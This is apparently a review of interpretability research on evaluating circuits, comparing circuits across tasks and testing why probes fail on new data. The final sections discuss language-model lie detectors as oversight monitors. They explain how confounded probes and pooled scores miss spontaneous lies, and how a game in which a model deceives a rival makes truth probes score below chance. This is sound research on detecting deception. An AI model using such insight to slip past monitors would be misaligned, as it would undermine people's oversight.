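They demonstrated this on the compiled network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. One of its connections supplies the attention head with token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Resampling therefore leaves the positions intact and the network works without that connection, but zero ablation erases them and makes the connection essential. The paper that introduced ACDC counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested methods that rely on resampling, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues left it out of the correct circuit and had every method score connections, all three methods they tested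 recovered the circuit perfectly. So even for a network compiled from a known program, researchers can't say which circuit is correct without choosing an ablation.

The score also depends on the level of detail at which a circuit is evaluated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits in Pythia models had accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher when the evaluation kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit than when it kept only the connections the discovery method had selected.

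### What a good average leaves out

A circuit can earn a high score by copying the model's successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce its mistakes. They tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using a faithfulness formula in which an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

| Ablation | Faithfulness | Same answer where the model is right | Same answer where the model is wrong |
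|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned constants | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The ablation with the lowest faithfulness score reproduced the most of GPT-2 small's errors. The model gets fewer than 1% of these sentences wrong, so its errors hardly affect an average.

The circuit failed to reproduce some of the model's errors because it left out heads that contributed to them. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and token position, the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement with the model on sentences the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit usually named the right person when the model named the wrong one, so it was little help in explaining those errors.

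Models often make errors by a small margin, so small changes can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins, the gap shrank in several tasks but remained in all their IOI tests.

### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, standardises many of these choices so that people can compare methods. Its four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Its five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and the small IOI model with a planted circuit.

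One of its two tracks tests circuit discovery. Each prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement activations, and faithfulness is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. To avoid depending on one cutoff, *MIB* measures f for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and computes two areas:

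CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the fraction of connections kept. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits do the task well, while a low CMD (circuit-model distance) means they behave like the model, including its weaknesses.

If a method's circuits have f = 1.5 at every size, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. A method whose circuits have f = 0.9 at every size has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, so it does worse on CPR but better on CMD. The same reversal occurred in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), where a method called MAttr beat a rival on CPR, mostly because its circuits produced larger logit differences than the full model. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for the rival, where a perfect total would be 12.

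*MIB* found that EAP-IG did best on average. It tested two versions, one that averages gradients over changes to the input and another that averages them over changes to the activations. The table shows some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
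| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The three gradient methods far outperformed random circuits in every case, and methods that scored whole components usually did worse than those that scored connections. But the order of the three gradient methods changed with the task and model. For example, EAP-IG on activations was best for IOI in Qwen but worst of the three for the science questions in Llama.

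Exact patching gave the most surprising results, because EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. It did best on GPT-2 small but badly on the same task in Qwen, so a researcher who had tested it only on GPT-2 small would have had good reason to recommend it. *MIB* suggests two reasons for the poor result in Qwen. Exact patching is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

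### Locating a variable

The other track of *MIB* tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For addition, the proposed quantity is the carried 1. Computing 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but computing 30 + 47 does not. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

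Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall. It learns directions using the known answers to such swaps. The other methods learned which SAE latents, principal components or raw activation dimensions to swap. *MIB* calls the raw dimensions neurons. SAE latents did no better than neurons. In Gemma, for the position of the correct answer to an easy science question, the average score across layers was 76% for DAS, 63% for neurons, 54% for SAE latents and 43% for swapping the entire activation.

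The study used publicly available SAEs, and better ones might score higher. This track also assumes that the researcher already knows which variable to look for, whereas people often use SAEs to discover concepts they had not thought of. Still, the finding is consistent with that of Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs with random parts did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard metrics.

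No method convincingly found the carried one. Scores were at chance in Gemma and only slightly better in Llama. *MIB* suggests that the models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. We can't tell from the score alone whether the method failed or the hypothesis was wrong.

### An open competition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used *MIB*'s private test data. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from several methods, and its combination of four had the highest CPR in all three settings it entered.

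Another team noticed that a connection's EAP-IG score could change sign between samples of prompts. They resampled the training prompts repeatedly and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. This filter, combined with a better way of selecting from the remaining connections, gave excellent CMD scores on IOI in all four models. But on the colour questions in Llama, the method's CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Their method matched the best result for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but had a CMD of 0.57 for IOI in Qwen.

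In the other track, one team made significant gains by using nonlinear functions to locate variables. Arad and colleagues see this as progress, but methods this flexible also need testing on random networks.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

*MIB* makes scores comparable, but it takes for granted that a better score means a better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested that assumption by giving each circuit two scores. The first was ordinary faithfulness on 100 prompts. The second was its agreement with the full model on 100 new prompts:

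Q = share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness. Both circuits in a pair were the same size, since a larger one might do better just by keeping more of the network.

The team started with published circuits for four tasks and made variants by replacing some of each circuit's components with components from outside the circuit. Under resampling, KL faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of the pairs of variants, depending on the task. In one task, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes a range of years, and the second year must be later than the first. For this task, Q counts valid years instead of matching answers. Misranking on this task rose from 4.4% of pairs under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness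 had a Q that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. When the team compared the published IOI circuit with its variants, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that came from the same method:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss in Q | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
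|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The losses in the third column, for pairs misranked under resampling, are small. Chance probably accounts for some of these cases, because with only 100 test prompts a single prompt can make a one-point difference. Many of the competing circuits were also nearly equally good. Zero ablation is the more serious problem, since it misranked around 40% of pairs for every method.

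Using a different formula hardly helped. Under resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference 16.4%, and a similar score based on probabilities 17.6%. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers software that reports six checks instead of one faithfulness score. More checks are useful if they fail in different cases, but Geng and colleagues' three formulas often failed together. Across the three ablations, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%).

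### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these failures to context distortion. A head inside the circuit reads from the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of components outside the circuit. Ablation replaces those outputs, so the head receives an input it might never receive in normal use and computes something different. A circuit can score well because its parts are robust to these replacements, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well.

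Here is an example with invented numbers. A model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. Circuits A and B have the same number of connections.

Circuit A contains the head the model uses. The circuit's logit difference is 1.1 × s, where s is a signal from a component outside the circuit. In the intact model s is 2 on every prompt, so the logit difference is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Circuit B contains a cruder head that ignores s. It matches the model exactly on 90 of 100 prompts, but on the other ten it gives the model's answer a probability of 0.4.

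Under resampling, s comes from another prompt and is still 2. Circuit A therefore agrees with the model on all 100 prompts and circuit B on 90, so A is better.

Under zero ablation, s becomes 0. Circuit A's logit difference is then 0 and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5:

KL for A = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

Circuit B is unaffected. Its KL is 0 on 90 prompts and about 0.55 on the other ten:

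KL for B = (90 · 0 + 10 · 0.55) / 100 ≈ 0.06

The faithfulness scores are −0.37 for A and −0.06 for B, so the worse circuit scores higher. If we set s back to 2 and leave the other ablated components at zero, A's KL returns to 0 and A scores higher than B.

Geng and colleagues did the same with real circuits. They picked 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake also appeared on new prompts, and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. Evidently, an activation from a real prompt can still be the wrong input for a circuit processing another prompt.

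In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough. This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to misranking, although the restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not have computed itself. Geng and colleagues therefore treat restoration as a diagnosis and don't propose it as a new score.

Q is an imperfect yardstick because it also relies on resampling. In the invented example, resampling leaves s intact and so favours circuit A. But if we also want to explain how the model produces s, A is incomplete and should score lower, as it does under zero ablation. The 53.4% on Greater-Than may therefore partly reflect two ablations testing different claims, as Miller and colleagues would expect. The failures under resampling are harder to explain this way, since both scores then use the same kind of ablation. Also, a circuit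 with a high Q gives the model's answers, but it could do so by a different mechanism.

### Many circuits with a perfect score

Even a flawless score would not settle which explanation is right if several circuits achieved it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to list the possible explanations. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

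(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logic gates each neuron could be computing, given its activations. Each perfect circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

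Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from the algorithm. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for parts of the network that responded to swapped activations exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so this approach didn't single out one explanation either.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one either.

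These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the team acknowledges that larger models might behave differently. Yavuz found some evidence of the same problem in language models, though. He used questions such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires the model to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Copying in the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, often made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Among the questions where copying all 12 reversed this ranking, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model.

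Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits' connections differed, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

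Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the words and got a less reassuring result. He ran circuit discovery for IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Some of that disagreement arises because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers.

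### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues respond to their own finding by arguing that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same results. If two circuits both predict a model's behavior and let an engineer change it, the engineer may not need to choose between them. For some of the questions Yavuz tested, an engineer can change the model's preferred answer with either of two separate groups of neurons.

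The reply is weaker when the claim is about the mechanism itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many interpretability claims are about which component carries out which step, and evidence that fits several components equally well cannot support such a claim. An engineer who disables one group of neurons to remove a behaviour may find that another group still produces it.

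Mahale gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic. Two auditors could easily file contradictory accounts of the same model, even if both used the same software and defensible settings. In his experiment, 48% of the usable settings attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones.

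## Does a circuit found on one task hold for other prompts and tasks?

A circuit found on one task usually holds for some variants of that task and fails on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of variants and found only 43 in which each variant's circuit also worked on the other. Circuits for different tasks often share components. This can mean the tasks share a mechanism, or only that the components are so large that almost every task needs them.

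### The circuit for indirect object identification

Many of these tests start from the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Its seven classes of heads play these roles in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
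| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and make them less likely |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly idle, but copy the name if the Name Movers stop working |

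Together they carry out the algorithm of removing repeated names and outputting the one that is left.

The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Movers two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The position signal matters more. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position signal coming from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Altering only the name signal had less than 8% of that effect. A mechanism that works mainly with positions does not depend on the words being names, so other tasks could plausibly use it.

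### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed up Wang and colleagues' test with sentences that mention both names twice. One kind of prompt inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so the algorithm would remove both names and have nothing to output. A longer version mentions "Mary" three times. The table gives average logit differences, where a positive number means a preference for "Mary":

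| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model was less confident on the new prompts but still usually right. A logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" a probability of 89% if we consider only the two names.

The original circuit did even better than the model because of the way researchers test circuits, so its score isn't evidence that it generalises well. On the original sentences, only the second "John" had mattered as an input to the heads that detect duplicates. The circuit therefore keeps the connections from that word and replaces those from all other words with averages. On the new prompts, this stops these heads from detecting the second "Mary", so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to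 the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but strongly favours "John" in the circuit.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The only additions were 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, which feed the extra mentions into the heads that already handled "John". These circuits kept about 77% of the model's logit difference.

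So the circuit's components carried over to the new prompts, but the algorithm did not. "Remove duplicated names" describes the heads' effect only when one name repeats. When both repeat, the heads suppress both to different degrees, and the model prefers the right one less strongly. Two S-Inhibition Heads still attend mostly to "John", which may be why the model usually succeeds. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and one Previous Token Head attends mainly to whichever name came first. How these influences combine is still unclear.

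### Variants of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a failure only when the circuit did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. In 86 of the 136 pairs of variants, one circuit worked on both variants but the other worked only on its own. In 7 pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant.

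Transfer varied greatly between tasks. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did. In another task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

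Searching for a circuit on a mixture of prompts can hide this problem. Rai and colleagues ran one search in Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of addition and box questions. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as high as circuits made for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit seems to combine them, since most of its connections also appear in one or both of the separate circuits, but its faithfulness scores alone would not have shown this.

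*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that circuits are less likely to hold when more of the task changes. The circuits it studied, for telling living things from objects, mostly still worked when either the prompts or the type of answer changed, but often failed when both did, even where the full model could do the task.

Even when the same heads appear on every prompt, they may do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that made each head attend where it did. The circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names in GPT-2 small and finer details of wording in Pythia-160M, and the same heads received different signals in different groups. On translations of the task into other languages,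 the models reused components, but the signals were often specific to the language.

### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in a different task. After one solved example, the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so they used GPT-2 medium. They first found the IOI circuit in this larger model, with small differences. For example, a negative head attended only to the repeated name and made the model less likely to predict it.

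On the colour task, the model also detects a repeated word ("pencil") and uses it to decide what to copy. But here the repetition helps it find the right answer, whereas in IOI it helps exclude the wrong one. Three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question, replace three inhibition heads and the negative head. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25 (78%). GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads the size of these circuits would share only about two.

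The model always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers by hand. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was almost bound to help. That change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads, which come later in the network, is more informative. When the researchers corrected the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer,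 as expected from the IOI circuit. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore seems to work on both tasks, even though the model doesn't normally use it well for colours.

Merullo and colleagues also point out that circuits for different tasks do not always overlap. In GPT-2 small, the published circuit for the Greater-Than task shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. But that comparison covers only attention heads, and the result changes when circuits can include MLP blocks.

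### Measuring consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures two properties of circuits that faithfulness scores don't capture. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific if its parts matter more for that task than for others.

The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. The five models had 2 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples of each task, using two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with one calculated by modified rules, such as treating attention weights as constants.

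The top 10% of components for example i form that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The components that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits form the task's circuit, S. Then

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where the bars count components. Here is a small case with four examples and three components in each circuit:

C₁ = {a, b, c}, C₂ = {a, b, d}, C₃ = {a, b, e}, C₄ = {a, c, f}

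Only a, b and c appear in at least two of the four circuits, so S = {a, b, c}. S contains all of C₁ and two-thirds of each of the other circuits, so reuse is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 75%. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the model, almost no component would appear in at least half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be close to zero.

Jaccard overlap compares the circuits of two tasks:

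J = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

If task A's circuit is {a, b, c} and task B's is {a, b, g}, they share two of four distinct components, so their Jaccard overlap is J = 0.5. The 78% that Merullo and colleagues reported is also a Jaccard overlap.

The specificity gap shows whether a task depends more on its own circuit than on other circuits:

gap = accuracy lost on removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost on removing other tasks' circuits

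Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Removing the addition circuit lowers this to 30%, a loss of 60 points. Removing the circuits for two other tasks instead, each separately, lowers it to 40% and 34%, an average loss of 53 points. Removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy by only 7 points more than that average, so most of the damage is not specific to addition.

### Large parts are shared, small parts vary

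Li and Subramani repeated the analysis using individual MLP neurons as the units. The extra loss in the table is the accuracy lost by removing a task's circuit minus the accuracy lost by removing the same number of randomly chosen units, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Extra loss compared with a random set | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
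| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

A circuit made of whole components and found with EAP-IG could easily pass the usual checks and still be little evidence of how the model performs the task. It recurs across examples, and removing it does far more harm than removing random parts, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm. The difference between removing the two circuits stayed small, at 1.6 points, when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

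MLP blocks explain much of this. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, they make up 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each example's circuit has room for 24 components and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 blocks must share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85, whatever the tasks are. Removing such a circuit removes nearly every MLP block, which would probably stop the model from working on any task. It also leaves too few blocks to form a comparable random set, so the extra loss in that model is hard to interpret.

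In the other models, circuits can differ more between tasks, but most of the components they share are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, as heads commonly do when they aren't contributing to the output.

Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani separated the components found only in the addition circuit from those it shared with another task's circuit. Removing the addition-only components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task's circuit harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

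The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Someone who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a RelP circuit for IOI could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

Neuron circuits were much more specific to their own task, but the neurons that recurred made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Some of that specificity may arise because removing a neuron circuit takes out much less of the model than removing the other kind, and so is less likely to disable every task at once. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit contains under 1% of the MLP neurons.

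In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent, with average reuse of 17.3% against 9.4% for neurons.

The IOI results suggest that consistency may be low because different latents represent different names. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own most important latents made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the ones that identify the name differ from sentence to sentence. A model could therefore apply the same procedure to "Mary" and "Susan" and still get a low reuse score.

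### Shared mechanism or coarse unit?

Two tasks' circuits can overlap perfectly at the level of MLP blocks even if the tasks share no computation. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and if addition uses one group of them and indirect object identification (IOI) uses another, the block belongs in both circuits. The overlap would be the same if both tasks used the same neurons in the same way. Removing the whole block harms both tasks in either case, so this ablation doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

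Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including Merullo and colleagues' study, did not settle whether shared components reflect a shared algorithm or are needed for everything the model does. They also point out that reuse does not necessarily mean the method is flawed, because a model may generalise well by applying the same operations to many tasks.

The two explanations make different predictions about moving activations between tasks. Suppose an attention head is in the circuits for both names and colours, and seems to signal which of the listed options to ignore. We record its output on an IOI sentence where the name to ignore comes first, and insert that output while the model answers a colour question. If the signal means the same in both tasks, the model should become less likely to choose the first colour. An output from a sentence where the name to ignore comes second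 should make it less likely to choose the second colour. If the head has unrelated functions in the two tasks, inserting its output should not shift the choice of colour in this way, though it may make the model worse overall. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test, but they set the heads' attention by hand instead of transplanting it from IOI.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* made such swaps between prompts with rare and common words in its copying task and found the activations interchangeable. It also measured how much circuits overlap when word frequency stays about the same. In the largest model, two searches on words of similar frequency gave circuits with an average overlap of only 0.39, compared with 0.37 for words of different frequency. Without that comparison, an overlap of 0.37 might have looked like evidence of two mechanisms.

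The study included a case with two different mechanisms to check that its test didn't always find a shared one. Small transformers learned to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Swaps can also work in only one direction. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) moved activations between sentence templates in a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Activations from more complex templates worked in the simplest one, but not the other way around. The circuit worked for new subjects and verbs, but not when an adverb came before the verb.

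A successful swap is less convincing when both tasks have the same possible answers, because the swapped activation may carry the answer itself. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, where the shared components might combine evidence the same way in both tasks or only process the answer the same way.

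Using tasks with different answers largely avoids the problem of copied answers. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) tested a Qwen model on sequences such as weekdays, months and musical notes, and found little overlap between the circuits for different tasks. Activations from one task still helped to repair another, with an average score of 0.252 (95% interval 0.162 to 0.349), where zero means no better than control activations. A copied answer is unlikely to explain the repair, because a month cannot be the answer to a question about weekdays. The tasks therefore appear to share some structure that the overlap between their circuits did not show.

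## Why do probes that pass their tests fail on new data?

Probes often fail on new data because they learned a property that merely coincided with the intended one in the training data. If the test examples come from the same source, the coincidence holds there too, so the probe scores well whichever property it learned. For example, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 when true and false answers came with different system prompts to 0.328 when they came with the same prompt. A probe can also learn the right property and still miss it, for instance when a harmful request takes up a few words of a very long prompt and the probe averages over the whole prompt.

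### Two properties with the same labels

Suppose we want a probe that detects whether a model's answer is true. We tell the model to answer factual questions correctly, and save its activations on correct and incorrect answers. Every true answer follows the instruction and every false one breaks it. Say the model encodes truth in one dimension and compliance with the instruction in another, three times as strongly:

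h = (t, 3c)

Here t is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and c is 1 for an answer that complies and −1 for one that does not. In the training data t always equals c, so true answers have the activation (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3). Researchers usually fit linear probes by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Here that gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because relying on the stronger dimension separates the answers with smaller weights. Up to a constant, the probe's score is

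score = 1 · t + 3 · 3c = t + 9c

True answers score 10 and false ones −10, so the AUROC is 1. New questions of the same kind give the same result.

Now we tell the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer, "Yes", breaks the instruction, so its score is 1 − 9 = −8. The false answer, "No", scores −1 + 9 = 8. If all the test questions are like this, every false answer ranks above every true one and the AUROC is 0. The model encodes truth exactly as before. A probe with weights (1, 0) would have been right both times, but the training labels gave no reason to prefer it.

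Testing on a mixture of the two kinds of question hides the problem. With equal numbers of each, true answers score 10 or −8 and false ones score −10 or 8. The true answer ranks higher in three of the four combinations, so the AUROC is 0.75. The probe looks mediocre, although it ranks answers perfectly on one kind of question and backwards on the other.

Pooled scores can hide failures in published detectors too. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. An added instruction prompted most of the lies in the test data, and only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous. The detectors separated prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that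 the detectors are broken, because the spontaneous lies they missed were subtle. But a monitor presumably most needs to catch spontaneous lies, and these barely affect the pooled score.

Control tasks detect probes that memorise arbitrary labels. They would not expose a probe confounded by compliance, because compliance is a real property that the activations encode.

### When a truth probe scores below chance

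*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every training example, and studies it with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

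With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same. Fitting a probe to either label is therefore the same calculation and produces the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. For any probe fitted only to ally trials and tested on rival trials,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

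A truth probe that scores 0.1 would therefore score 0.9 if it were graded against the prescribed answers. Its below-chance score is not enough to show that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, though that is a natural reading.

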